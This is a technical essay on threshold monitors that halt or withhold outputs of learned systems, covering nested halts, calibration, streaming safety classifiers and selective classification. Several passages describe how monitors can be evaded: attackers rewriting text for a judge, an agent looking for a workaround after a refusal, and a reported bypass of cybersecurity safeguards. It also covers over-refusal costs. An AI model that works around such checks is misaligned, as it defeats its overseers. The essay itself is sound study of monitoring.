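# Threshold monitors that halt learned systems, and what can be proved about making them stricter

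## Scores, thresholds and what stricter means

A runtime monitor is a program that observes another system while it runs and decides whether to allow the system's next output. Engineers have long used monitors, such as firewalls, with ordinary software. More recently they have added them to learned systems, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. A neural network trained this way has no full specification to check it against, and testers easily find failures in it. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) doubt that a network can meet the standards of safety-critical software on its own, and they look for a guarantee that covers the network and a monitor together.

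Many such monitors compare a score with a threshold. Suppose a bank runs a chatbot that answers customers' questions from the bank's own documents. On Amazon's Bedrock platform, the bank can switch on a check that gives each answer a grounding score, a number for how well the source text supports the answer. According to AWS, Amazon's cloud business, if an answer scores below a chosen threshold, the customer instead gets a message that the bank wrote beforehand. The chatbot is the learned system, the check is the monitor, and the prepared message is the fallback, meaning whatever takes over when the monitor halts the system. In other systems, the fallback may be silence, a refusal, a human reviewer or a simpler controller.

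The bank chooses the fallback separately from the threshold. AWS's *API GuardrailContextualGroundingFilter*, the technical reference for the same check, lists two actions the bank can set. "BLOCK" replaces the answer with the prepared message, and "NONE" only reports the detection. Under "NONE", a higher threshold produces more reports, but the customer still sees every answer.

### Two directions of score

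A higher threshold on Amazon's check stops more answers, and AWS suggests a high one for customer-facing uses in finance, where inaccurate content is less tolerable. The filters on Google's Gemini models rate how probable it is that content is unsafe, so a lower threshold stops more content. In Google's *Safety settings*, "Block few" stops only content with a high probability of being unsafe, while "Block most" stops content with a low probability or higher.

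Raising the threshold can only add halts in Amazon's check, but it removes them in Google's. Amazon's monitor uses a safety score, which is higher when the output looks safer, and halts the system when the score falls below the threshold. Google's uses a hazard score, which is higher when the output looks more dangerous, and halts the system when the score reaches the threshold.

Researchers, like vendors, differ in whether raising a threshold flags more or less. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026), the monitor raises an alarm when the safety score of a language model's output drops below a threshold λ, so a larger λ flags more. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) studies software agents that send email and move money. A judging model flags an agent's action if its score is at or above a threshold θ, so a larger θ flags less.

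Knowing whether a score measures danger or safety is not enough to tell whether raising a monitor's setting makes it stricter. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020) compute a hazard for each action available to a learning agent, defined as the lowest probability of disaster still achievable after the agent takes that action. They forbid an action if δ times its hazard exceeds the hazard of the safest action available, so raising δ forbids more even though the score measures danger. Suppose the safest action carries a 1% risk and another carries 4%. At δ = 0.2, the riskier action is allowed because 0.2 × 4% is 0.8%. At δ = 0.5, the product is 2%, so the action is forbidden.

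Jansen and colleagues use the terms "stricter" and "more permissive" for settings, which are better terms. A threshold is stricter than another if it stops every output the other stops, and perhaps more; the other is then looser. A stricter threshold is higher for a safety score and lower for a hazard score.

When a guard has two thresholds, changing both can produce a setting that is neither stricter nor looser than the old one, so saying that the guard was "tightened" may have no definite meaning. The guard in *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) gives a hazard score to each token (a word or piece of a word) of a chatbot's answer. It fires if one token reaches 0.975 or if two tokens in a row reach 0.70. Lowering either threshold alone makes the guard stricter. But if the single-token threshold is lowered to 0.95 and the pair threshold is raised to 0.80, an answer with one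 isolated high score of 0.96 triggers the guard only under the new setting, while an answer whose highest scores are two neighbouring tokens at 0.75 triggers it only under the old one.

### Nested halts

When a monitor has a single threshold, a stricter version stops every output the original stops. Let s(x) be the safety score of an output x, and take two thresholds a ≤ b. The monitor with threshold a stops x exactly when s(x) < a. In that case s(x) < b, so the monitor with threshold b stops x too. For a hazard score h, the monitor with threshold d stops x when h(x) ≥ d, and a stricter threshold is some c ≤ d. If h(x) ≥ d, then h(x) ≥ c, so the monitor with threshold c also stops x.

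This relation is called nested halts, meaning that every output stopped at the looser threshold is also stopped at the stricter one. With safety thresholds of 0.6 and 0.7, an answer scoring 0.55 fails both, one scoring 0.65 fails only the stricter, and one scoring 0.8 passes both. Raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.7 affects only outputs that score at least 0.6 but less than 0.7, so it changes nothing if no outputs score in that range.

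The proof doesn't depend on what s measures, so it would hold even if s counted the vowels in the answer. Lenin and colleagues found that a guard trained on conventional data had learned to score the user's question instead of the answer. On matched pairs, each with one safe and one unsafe answer to the same question, it handled only 13.9% of the pairs correctly. When two answers get the same score, every threshold stops both or neither. Halts still nested for that guard, but tightening it would mostly have meant refusing more questions.

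What the proof does use is that x, s(x) and the comparison stay put while the threshold moves, and each of these can fail.

- *The same output.* Language models usually draw their words at random, so two runs on one question give two different answers. A stricter monitor may well pass the second answer after a looser one stopped the first. Nesting then holds for each answer separately, and for the frequencies of stops over many runs, provided that the threshold does not change how the model draws its answers.
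- *The same score.* A vendor who updates the scoring model along with the threshold has changed two things, and the outputs stopped before need not be among those stopped after. An attacker can produce the same effect. Ray considers one who knows both the scoring function and the threshold and rewrites the text that the judge reads, while the action itself stays as it was. Faced with a stricter bar, such an attacker can rewrite harder, and then the score depends on the threshold.
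- *No reaction to the stop.* In *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), a rule-based check stands between an agent and its tools. When the check rejects a call, the agent receives a structured message in place of the tool's result and may re-plan. What it proposes next depends on what the monitor did.

The last case shows the difference between closed loop, where the monitor's decisions affect what the system proposes later, and open loop, where they do not. A filter run over a fixed file of recorded answers is a clear example of open loop.

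Where the assumptions hold, nesting also means that, over a fixed population of outputs, a stricter threshold cannot lower the false-alarm rate or raise the miss rate. A false alarm occurs when the monitor stops a safe output, and a miss occurs when it lets an unsafe one through. Schirmer and colleagues use this result to choose a threshold. They set a tolerable false-alarm rate, then take the strictest λ whose estimated rate on labelled examples, corrected for sample size, stays within it. Because the false-alarm rate cannot fall as λ rises, every looser threshold would also have met the limit. A stricter threshold can reduce misses while increasing false alarms, so a claim that it lowers risk is incomplete unless it specifies which risk.

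### What a stop does to the run

A learned system seldom produces just one output. The sequence of outputs or actions that actually took effect is the trace, and a monitor can shape it in several ways. Picture an assistant that proposes a bank transfer above the customer's daily limit. The monitor can halt: it ends the run, and nothing further comes out. It can block, refusing this transfer while the assistant carries on. Or it can replace the transfer with another action, such as a smaller one. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, modelled these powers as abstract machines that edit a program's stream of actions by cutting it off, suppressing single actions or inserting new ones. (Amazon's "BLOCK" is, in these terms, a replacement, since the prepared message takes the answer's place.)

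Which of these is harmless depends on the requirement the monitor protects. Alpern and Schneider (1986), in *Recognizing Safety and Liveness*, informally describe a safety property as one under which some "bad thing" does not happen during execution. More exactly, every violation shows in some finite beginning of the trace. The daily limit is a safety property because once the total exceeds it, no later action can undo the violation. Ray's example, "Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", is not a safety property, because the confirmation might still come however long the customer has waited.

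Extra halting cannot violate a safety property, because a trace that satisfies the property still satisfies it when cut short. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) analyses monitors that can only terminate the program they watch, and shows that ruling out more executions never violates a policy such a monitor can enforce. The same guarantee does not hold for the confirmation rule, because a monitor that halts between the payment and the confirmation causes the violation the rule forbids.

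### More stops, earlier stops, less harm

Someone who says they have made a monitor stricter may mean that it stops more outputs, that it stops a run no later than before, or that less harm results. People easily confuse these claims, but each needs different evidence.

In open loop, it follows directly from nested halts that a stricter monitor stops at least as many outputs as a looser one. The stricter monitor also stops a run no later, because if every output that trips the looser threshold also trips the stricter one, the first trip at the stricter threshold cannot come after the first trip at the looser. For a stream of words, the argument has to take some care over what the score at each moment depends on. Neither claim requires an experiment or depends on the score being any good.

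Proving that a stricter threshold does no more harm requires assumptions about the world. For a monitor that halts, one sufficient set is that the system proposes the same outputs in the same order whatever the threshold, only outputs that enter the trace cause harm, extending a trace never reduces its total harm, and the fallback adds no harm. The trace under the stricter threshold is then either the same as the trace under the looser one or an initial segment of it, so the harm is no greater.

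Each premise can easily fail. A chatbot that states a drug dose in one sentence and the daily maximum in the next may do more harm if the monitor cuts it off between the two. The fallback may also be worse than the output it replaces, for instance when a machine stops in moving traffic. Even if the premises hold, the conclusion is only that harm is no greater. If every output between the two thresholds was safe, tightening only adds false alarms.

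In closed loop, a stricter monitor can stop the agent fewer times. Suppose an agent's first, mildly suspicious request passes at the looser setting and leads it to make ten forbidden requests, each of which the monitor blocks. At the stricter setting, the monitor blocks the first request and the agent drops the plan, so the run ends with one block instead of ten. A refusal may also lead the agent to look for a workaround and propose a harmful action that it would not otherwise have proposed. Nested halts still holds for each proposal taken alone, but the two runs no longer contain the same proposals.

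### The monitor that stops everything

A monitor whose safety threshold is above the highest possible score stops every output. It has no misses, but it makes the system useless. Versions of this monitor appear throughout the literature. Bensalem and colleagues imagine one so restrictive that every input triggers a warning, and they call the resulting network safe although it performs badly. Schneider's limit case is a policy that permits no executions.

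Ligatti and colleagues require a monitor to be both sound and transparent. Soundness means that everything the monitor outputs obeys the rule, and transparency means that it preserves the behaviour of runs that already obeyed the rule. A monitor that outputs nothing is sound for any property they consider but fails transparency for nearly all of them. It counts as sound because they explicitly assume that the empty sequence satisfies every property. This assumption is reasonable for a program that has not started yet, but less so for a controller holding an aircraft level, because sending no commands also affects how the aircraft flies.

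In practice, a calibration procedure can select the extreme threshold, which blocks everything. Ray used 23 judging models to score 132 short instructions, of which 97 were ordinary user tasks and 35 were goals that an attacker might plant. He then chose each model's threshold on half of the data by a method that guarantees a maximum average miss rate. With the maximum set at 5%, all 23 thresholds blocked everything. The sample size is enough to explain this result. With n unsafe examples for calibration, the method cannot guarantee a miss rate below 1/(n + 1) unless it blocks everything. Half of 35 is 17 or 18 examples, so this limit is just above 5%. With the maximum set at 10%, the threshold for one of the models, Gemma-2-9B, let some instructions through but still blocked 78% of the harmless ones.

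## A threshold that stops a language model mid-answer

Users usually read a chatbot's answer as it is being written, so a monitor that waits for the finished answer judges text they have already read. Schirmer and colleagues study a monitor that scores the answer while the model is still writing it. A second model, the verifier, uses the question and the text so far to estimate the probability that the answer is safe. The monitor raises an alarm at the first step where this probability drops below the threshold λ. A step can be a single token, one line of a calculation or one reply in a conversation. The alarm may trigger a review by a stronger verifier or a person, but in the simplest arrangement it ends the answer.

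### The first crossing

Suppose the five steps of an answer score 0.95, 0.80, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.30. With λ = 0.5, the monitor halts at step 5, the first step to score below 0.5. With λ = 0.65 it halts at step 3, and with λ = 0.85 at step 2. At λ = 0.65, the rise to 0.70 at step 4 makes no difference because the answer has already ended.

Raising λ never makes the monitor halt later. Nested halts applies at every step, so the step that trips a lower threshold also trips a higher one, unless an earlier step already has. The result also follows from the lowest score so far. The monitor has halted by step t exactly when the lowest score up to t is below λ, and a score below one λ is also below any higher λ.

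The proof compares two runs that contain the same words, so the threshold must not influence what the model writes. This condition holds as long as the monitor does nothing before it halts the model. Given the same random draws, the model writes the same text under both thresholds up to the earlier halt, and each score depends only on the question and the text up to that step. A single answer therefore stays in open loop until it ends. The argument would fail if the developer had trained the model against the monitor, because models trained at different thresholds may write differently.

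An answer that sets off an alarm at one λ also does so at any higher λ, so the earlier result about errors holds for whole answers as well as single outputs. Raising λ never reduces false alarms or increases misses. "Safe" and "unsafe" here describe the complete answer. Schirmer and colleagues count an unsafe answer as caught if the alarm comes at any step, even the last, so a lower miss rate doesn't necessarily mean that users read less harmful text.

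### Fewer alarms at a stricter setting

Some monitors pause instead of halting. For example, a monitor could let the model keep writing but hide each step that scores below λ. If five steps score 0.4, 0.6, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.4, then at λ = 0.5 the monitor hides steps 1, 3 and 5, which makes three separate pauses. At λ = 0.7 it hides all five steps in one pause.

The number of pauses fell from three to one, while the time paused rose from three steps to five. Time paused never falls as λ rises, because every step below the lower threshold is also below the higher one. The number of pauses can rise or fall, because a higher threshold can create new pauses or merge neighbouring ones. An operator who judged strictness by counting pauses would wrongly conclude that the higher threshold was less strict here. The monitor of Schirmer and colleagues avoids this problem because its alarm stays on once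 raised, so each run has at most one alarm.

Even for that monitor, a stricter threshold can increase detection delay, a common measure. Detection delay is the fraction of an answer's steps that the model completes before a correct alarm, averaged over the unsafe answers the monitor catches. For example, a model might give two unsafe answers of ten steps each. At the looser threshold, the monitor halts the first at step 2 and misses the second, so the average delay is 20%. At the stricter threshold, it still halts the first at step 2 but also halts the second at step 9, so the average is 55%. Neither answer ran longer than before, but the average rose because it now includes an answer that looked safe for most of its length.

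### Choosing the threshold from recorded answers

Knowing that thresholds are ordered doesn't tell an operator which one to use. Schirmer and colleagues choose theirs with conformal risk control, a method that Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2022. To limit false alarms, the operator collects n answers known to be safe, runs the verifier over each, and notes the lowest score each one received. An answer would set off a false alarm at λ exactly when its lowest score is below λ. Let k be the number of recorded answers for which this happens. The rule takes the largest λ that satisfies

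(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε,

where ε is the false-alarm rate the operator will tolerate. The extra 1 in the numerator treats the next, unseen answer as if it were certain to be a false alarm.

With 99 safe answers and a target of 5%, (k + 1)/100 must not exceed 0.05, so the rule permits at most 4 false alarms. If the six lowest scores are 0.12, 0.20, 0.31, 0.38, 0.44 and 0.47, the rule sets λ = 0.44, because four answers score below 0.44 and any higher threshold would stop a fifth answer.

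If nothing distinguishes a new safe answer from the recorded ones, its lowest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The answer sets off an alarm only if that score is among the five lowest, which happens with probability 5/100. This guarantee doesn't depend on the verifier's quality. A verifier that scored at random would still meet the 5% limit, but it would catch few unsafe answers.

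The general theorem covers any loss between 0 and 1, where a loss is a quantity the operator wants to keep small on average. Here the loss is 1 for a false alarm and 0 otherwise. The proof uses a hypothetical operator who can also see the new answer's loss. This operator would choose λ*, the largest threshold at which the average loss over all n + 1 answers is at most ε. The real operator must count the unseen loss as 1, the worst case, and so chooses a threshold no higher than λ*.

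Here the proof requires a monotone loss, one that never falls as λ rises. The new answer's loss at the chosen threshold is then no greater than its loss at λ*. Its expected loss at λ* is at most ε, because the new answer is equally likely to be any of the n + 1 answers, whose average loss at λ* is at most ε.

If the loss can rise when the threshold falls, choosing a lower threshold is no longer a safe precaution. With the hiding monitor above, an operator who wanted few pauses might find that λ = 0.7 gives one pause per run, lower it to 0.5 out of caution, and get three. Losses that can either rise or fall as the threshold is lowered need other calibration methods.

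Pang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Variability*, state the technical conditions for a gate that decides whether to send a finished answer. Their loss counts an answer only if the gate sends it and it is factually wrong, so making the gate stricter never increases it. The loss must lie between 0 and 1. It must also be continuous from the right, which ensures that a loosest acceptable threshold exists. Finally, it must meet the target at the strictest setting, which it does trivially if the gate sends nothing there.

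An operator can limit misses in the same way, by calibrating on unsafe answers and taking the smallest λ that meets the limit. Schirmer and colleagues know of no earlier monitor for language models that offers such a guarantee. If this smallest λ is above the ceiling set by the other limit, no threshold meets both limits, and the operator needs a better score to meet them.

### A guarantee on average

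The 5% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new answers. An operator has only one calibration set, and its false-alarm rate may be higher. If the scores contain no ties, a binomial calculation shows that about 44% of sets of 99 safe answers lead to a threshold whose true false-alarm rate is above 5%.

Schirmer and colleagues also use a second procedure, which guarantees that the true false-alarm rate stays within the limit ε for all but a small fraction δ of calibration sets. It computes an upper confidence bound on that rate at each threshold and takes the largest λ whose bound is within ε. In the example of 99 answers, requiring 90% confidence reduces the permitted number of false alarms from four to one. This lowers the threshold from 0.44 to 0.20, so the monitor misses more unsafe answers. A larger calibration set would narrow the gap between the two procedures.

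Both procedures assume exchangeability, meaning that the recorded answers and the new ones could swap places without changing the probabilities. A new version of the chatbot or a new group of customers can break this assumption. Longer answers can too, because an answer with more steps has more chances to dip below λ. Using the monitor can also break the assumption, because customers whose answers were cut off may start to phrase their questions differently, and the operator's recorded answers would then no longer represent what the chatbot writes.

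The guarantee also doesn't apply to each kind of question separately. A monitor with an overall false-alarm rate of 5% could stop half of all safe answers about chemistry if few customers ask about chemistry.

### What the experiments found

Schirmer and colleagues first tested the monitor on MATH, a collection of math problems, where "unsafe" means the final answer is wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems and Mistral-7B-Instruct solved 26%. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a verifier trained to judge reasoning steps, supplied the scores, and OpenAI's o3-mini compared the final answers with the correct ones.

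They then turned to harmful content. Anthropic's Red Teaming data contains conversations in which people tried to get a model to give harmful replies. They scored each turn with Llama Guard, a general-purpose safety classifier. FineHarm contains single exchanges, which they scored with a small model that its developers had trained on FineHarm's training data to detect harm token by token.

The comparison monitor was e-valuator, which Sadhuka and colleagues published in 2025. It learns how scores typically develop in good and bad runs and accumulates evidence over the whole history of scores. The single threshold kept false alarms within their limits in every experiment. On Mistral's answers, one version of e-valuator exceeded the false-alarm limit when it was set at 5% or 10%.

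Schirmer and colleagues present their results as curves. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives approximate figures for a false-alarm target of 20%. Power is the share of unsafe answers that the monitor catches.

| Answers monitored | Power, single threshold | Power, e-valuator | Delay, single threshold | Delay, e-valuator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
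| MATH, Mistral-7B | 80% | 80% | 35% | 40% |
| MATH, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 76% | 40% | 49% |
| FineHarm | 99.5% | 99.5% | 14% | 14% |
| Anthropic Red Teaming | 32% | 54% | 26% | 55% |

On the mathematical problems, the simple monitor caught about as many wrong answers as e-valuator and did so earlier. On Red Teaming, it was faster but missed far more. Part of its speed there could come from the averaging problem described above, if the extra conversations that e-valuator caught turned harmful late, but that can't easily explain the whole gap. If e-valuator had caught the same 32% as the simple monitor at the same moments, the additional 22% would have had to set off its alarm 97% of the way through the conversation, on average. More likely, e-valuator also raises its alarm later in conversations that both monitors catch.

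The difference between FineHarm and Red Teaming comes more from the verifiers than from the thresholds. Power was close to 100% with a verifier trained for the task, while with Llama Guard it stayed below 80% for every monitor and every target. Changing λ only trades one kind of error for the other along a curve that the verifier fixes.

A verifier also adds computation, since a second model has to run at every step. Schirmer and colleagues tried to replace it with numbers the chatbot already produces, the probabilities it assigned to the tokens it chose. They scored each step by the lowest of these probabilities. On Mistral's mathematical answers, with a false-alarm target of about 30%, this score caught around half of the wrong answers, while the trained verifier caught more than 90%.

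The same false-alarm rate can affect users of different models very differently. Out of 1,000 problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 would solve about 900 and get 100 wrong. At a 20% false-alarm rate and 75% power, the monitor would stop 180 correct answers and 75 wrong ones, so most of its halts would be mistakes. Mistral would get about 740 wrong, and the monitor would stop 592 of those but only 52 of the 260 correct answers.

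### Classifiers in commercial use

A company with millions of users could not accept a 20% false-alarm rate. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a streaming monitor designed to block information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe its two classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers*. One reads the user's request, and the other assigns a hazard score after every token of the answer and stops it when the score exceeds a threshold. The researchers trained both on artificial examples that language models generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics, the "constitution".

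The output classifier is designed to predict from the first part of an answer whether the complete answer will be harmful. Because a halt is final, its designers gradually replaced the score at each token during training with the highest score so far. This is the hazard-score counterpart of the lowest safety score in the proof above. A brief spike then counts against the classifier even if the score comes down again, just as a brief spike during use would end the answer.

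An early prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website. Sharma and colleagues chose strict thresholds to find out whether the approach could withstand determined attackers at all. An improved version covering the same subjects had a false-alarm rate of about 1.74%. It also did better than the prototype against a sample of the recorded attacks, although those attackers had not had a chance to adapt to it.

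A looser threshold alone could not have produced this result, because changing the threshold on fixed scores cannot reduce both false alarms and misses. The classifiers themselves must have improved. Besides adjusting the thresholds, Sharma and colleagues had rewritten the list of permitted topics and made the training data more varied.

Sharma and colleagues tested a further version, restricted to chemical weapons, on 5,000 real conversations. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. False alarms rose more noticeably for questions related to chemistry. To set the two thresholds, they tried many combinations and kept the one that blocked the most attacks without exceeding fixed limits on false alarms. On multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, the false-alarm rate could rise by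 at most 0.5 percentage points.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the successor, mainly reduces the compute the system needs. Its researchers first replaced the request classifier with one that reads the request and the answer so far together, which worked better but used 50% more compute. They then put a classifier that uses less compute in front of it, so that most conversations never reach the second stage.

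In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, which takes little computation because it is a weighted sum of numbers the guarded model has already computed while writing. If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, a separate classifier examines the exchange, and the system uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to stop the answer. A false alarm by the probe alone uses some computing time but doesn't interrupt the user. Lowering the probe's threshold still makes the whole system stricter, because an answer stops only when both the probe's score and the weighted average are high enough.

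Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems. The last column counts attacks that obtained detailed answers to more than five of the dangerous test questions.

| System | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | Production queries refused | Serious breaches per 1,000 attack queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
| Request and answer read together | 150 | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
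| Two stages | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
| Probe followed by classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

The differences in cost are large and clear. The breach rates are less certain, because they rest on 13, 2, 5 and 1 breaches.

The size of the drop in refusals depends heavily on the baseline. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.05%. When Cunningham and colleagues ran the previous design, it refused 0.073% of queries, which makes the drop about a third. Two of their intermediate systems refused fewer queries than the final one. Anthropic describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, whereas Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all production queries refused. The estimated extra computing has fallen to about 1% of what the model itself uses.

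These figures also give a rough test of exchangeability. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of the first two systems in the table to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, but with the same thresholds the systems refused only 0.073% and 0.038% on Anthropic's traffic. At another company, whose users might differ from WildChat's in other ways, the rate could exceed 0.1%.

The 0.05% comes from a month of shadow deployment, in which a system scores real traffic without acting on it. This open-loop measurement doesn't account for users who would have rephrased a question after a halt and perhaps triggered another halt.

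### What the user has read before the halt

Halting an answer does not remove text the user has already seen. On FineHarm, the average correct alarm came after 14% of the answer, or about 70 words of a 500-word answer. On mathematical problems, a user would typically have read more than a third of a wrong solution before the halt. A stricter threshold can reduce how much the user sees, but several other delays do not depend on λ.

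There can be a delay between the score crossing the threshold and the software acting on it. During the 2025 tests, one attack appeared to defeat Anthropic's classifiers completely. Sharma and colleagues found that the output classifier had flagged the harmful answers, but a programming error had let up to 128 further tokens through. For that system, the proof that a stricter monitor halts no later still held for the time of the alarm, but the user kept receiving text after it.

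A developer may also accept a delay in monitoring to keep the chatbot fast. According to *Exstill* (2026), OpenAI sometimes runs one of its safety models asynchronously, so the answer doesn't wait for the safety model's result.

Smoothing can add a further delay. Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word doesn't end an answer, but a real jump in the score then takes several tokens to show. They also trained their probe differently from the 2025 classifier. If two answers share a harmless opening and only one turns harmful, a classifier trained to predict the outcome from the start will give the opening an intermediate score. Their training method lets the probe score the opening as harmless and react when the harmful part begins. This avoids false alarms on harmless openings but gives up some chance of an early warning.

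Standard success rates do not measure any of this. Cunningham and colleagues, like Schirmer and colleagues, count an attack as stopped if the classifier fires at any point in the answer, and acknowledge that this may understate how often attacks succeed.

What the user sees depends on the application. When Anthropic's classifier halts an answer partway, the application receives the text written so far with the stop reason "refusal", according to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells developers to treat the partial text as incomplete and discard it. An application that displayed the text as it arrived must remove it from the screen, but the user may already have read or copied it. Anthropic charges for the text it sent before the halt.

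The application must also remove or rephrase the exchange that triggered the halt before it continues, or the refusals will continue too. A halt therefore changes the input to later answers, which puts the conversation as a whole in closed loop, and the proof covers only each answer on its own.

### One model with different safeguards

In June 2026 Anthropic released the same underlying model under two names. It released Claude Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5 with fewer safeguards to a small group of partners working on defensive cybersecurity. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported on the day of release that a request to Fable 5 that triggers the safeguards goes to a less capable model, which at the time was Claude Opus 4.8. By August the fallback was Opus 5.

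Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it deliberately sets its classifiers to fire on some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this range of requests the safety margin and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The fallback makes a false alarm less harmful, since the user gets a weaker answer instead of none. Anthropic tells customers that users can turn the fallback off, in which case a blocked request pauses the conversation so that they can edit the request and try again.

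The fallback also makes it harder to tell what a model can do. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, another DeepLearning.AI article, reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because the safeguards refused or rerouted some of their test prompts. On the ProgramBench benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%.

One of Fable 5's safeguards, which restricted its use for developing advanced AI models, was at first hidden from users. After complaints, the company made it visible and apologised (Fortune, 2026). When a safeguard is hidden, a user who gets a worse answer because of a false alarm cannot recognise the error or report it.

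Anthropic has since changed the strictness of Fable 5's safeguards several times, mostly by retraining classifiers. In June, after Amazon researchers found a way around the cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

The biology safeguards, by contrast, became less restrictive. Fable 5 had launched with almost all biology questions blocked. In August Anthropic rewrote the rules behind the classifier and retrained it, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) illustrates the change as a boundary sliding along a line from harmless to harmful requests. That describes a new threshold on an unchanged score, but retraining changes the scores too, so the new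 classifier may block some requests that the old one passed. Anthropic checked that the new version still generally flags harmful and professional research content, but gives no miss rate for either version.

With Fable 5.1, in September, Anthropic also changed what counts as a mistake. *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity, partly because users may now search for software vulnerabilities, though not write code to exploit them. *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes verification programmes through which security teams and life scientists can apply for capabilities that the company withholds from other users. For those customers, a halt that would be correct for the general public is a false alarm, even if the request and its score are the same.

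## A model that withholds uncertain answers

A monitor can also withhold a completed answer if the model's confidence is too low. Researchers call this selective classification when the answer is one of a fixed list of labels, such as a diagnosis read from an X-ray. The confidence serves as a safety score, and the fallback is to give no answer or to refer the query to a human expert. The model's coverage is the share of queries it answers.

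A stricter threshold never increases the number of wrong answers, but it can make the remaining answers less reliable. Suppose a model receives ten queries. With a loose threshold, it answers eight and gets two wrong. With a stricter threshold, it answers only four, including the same two it gets wrong. It still answers 20% of all queries incorrectly, but the share of its answers that are wrong has doubled from 25% to 50%.

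### Joint and conditional risk

The joint risk is the probability that the model answers a query and gets it wrong. Raising the bar never increases this risk, because a higher bar withholds every answer that a lower one does and the number of queries stays the same. The conditional risk is the probability that an answer the model gives is wrong. It equals the joint risk divided by the coverage, which is the fraction of queries the model answers, so it rises whenever a higher bar reduces coverage by a larger proportion than it reduces the joint risk.

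A patient who has just received a diagnosis cares about the conditional risk, while a hospital that wants few undetected errors across all its patients cares about the joint risk. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) calls these selective risk and generalized risk. The most common overall score for such systems averages the conditional risk over all thresholds. This gives confident errors a lot of weight, because they stay in the numerator while the denominator shrinks as the threshold rises. Traub and colleagues average the joint risk instead. When they compared 13 ways of computing confidence on six datasets, this changed the ranking on five.

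Engineers who work on drones and self-driving cars had already defined broader measures. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) defines residual hazard as the harm that remains with the monitor in place, compared with a perfect model, and availability cost as the useful work lost because of the monitor. If wrong answers that get through are the only source of harm, and all are equally bad, residual hazard equals the joint risk. In the example above, it stays at 0.2 when the bar rises. If each correct answer withheld counts as one unit of lost work, the availability cost rises by 0.4 per query, so the stricter bar reduces useful work without improving safety.

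Residual hazard can also include harm from the fallback, as when a car brakes hard for an obstacle that isn't there, so it may rise when the threshold is made stricter. The joint risk cannot, because it counts every withheld answer as harmless.

### When the remaining answers improve

The conditional risk at the looser bar is a weighted average of the error rate among answers that clear only that bar and the error rate among answers that clear both bars. Tightening therefore lowers the conditional risk exactly when the newly withheld answers were wrong more often than the answers still given. In the example, all four newly withheld answers were correct, so the conditional risk rose.

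A score ranks errors correctly if the probability of an error never increases as the score goes up. With such a score, raising the threshold from any level withholds answers that are at least as error-prone as those that remain, so the conditional risk cannot rise. Real scores often come close to this on average over all users, but the ranking can still be reversed for some groups.

In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested standard networks on five datasets that contain a misleading cue. In one, the task is to find fluid around the lung in chest X-rays. Doctors commonly treat this condition with a chest tube, so a network can learn to look for the tube. It then does badly on patients who have the fluid but no tube, whose condition may still be untreated.

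Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the networks withheld more answers. For the group with the lowest initial accuracy, the results varied:

- On CelebA, a collection of photographs where the task was to identify hair colour, the group's accuracy fell.
- On the X-rays, on pictures of birds and on online comments, it rose at some thresholds and fell at others.
- On MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, it rose from 65% to 75% as overall coverage fell to half. The next-worst group went from 77% to 95%.

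Jones and colleagues explain these results with the margin, which is the model's confidence, counted as negative when the model is wrong. At a threshold τ, the model answers correctly where the margin is at least τ, answers wrongly where it is at most −τ, and withholds its answer in between. Suppose the margins in a group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the curve is centred at 0.5, the share of given answers that are right rises from 69% with no threshold to 82% at τ = 1. If it is centred at −0.5, the share falls from 31% to 18%.

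In that second group, the joint risk falls from 69% to 31%, while the conditional risk rises from 69% to 82%. Fewer people get a wrong answer, but the answers people do get are more likely to be wrong. For symmetric margin distributions, Jones and colleagues prove that the accuracy with no bar, together with a condition on the shape of the curve, determines whether accuracy steadily improves or worsens as the bar rises.

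This suggests reducing the model's accuracy gaps between groups before adjusting the threshold. When Jones and colleagues trained models to reach similar accuracy in every group, withholding uncertain answers improved accuracy for every group. Their training method requires a group label for each training example, which developers often lack.

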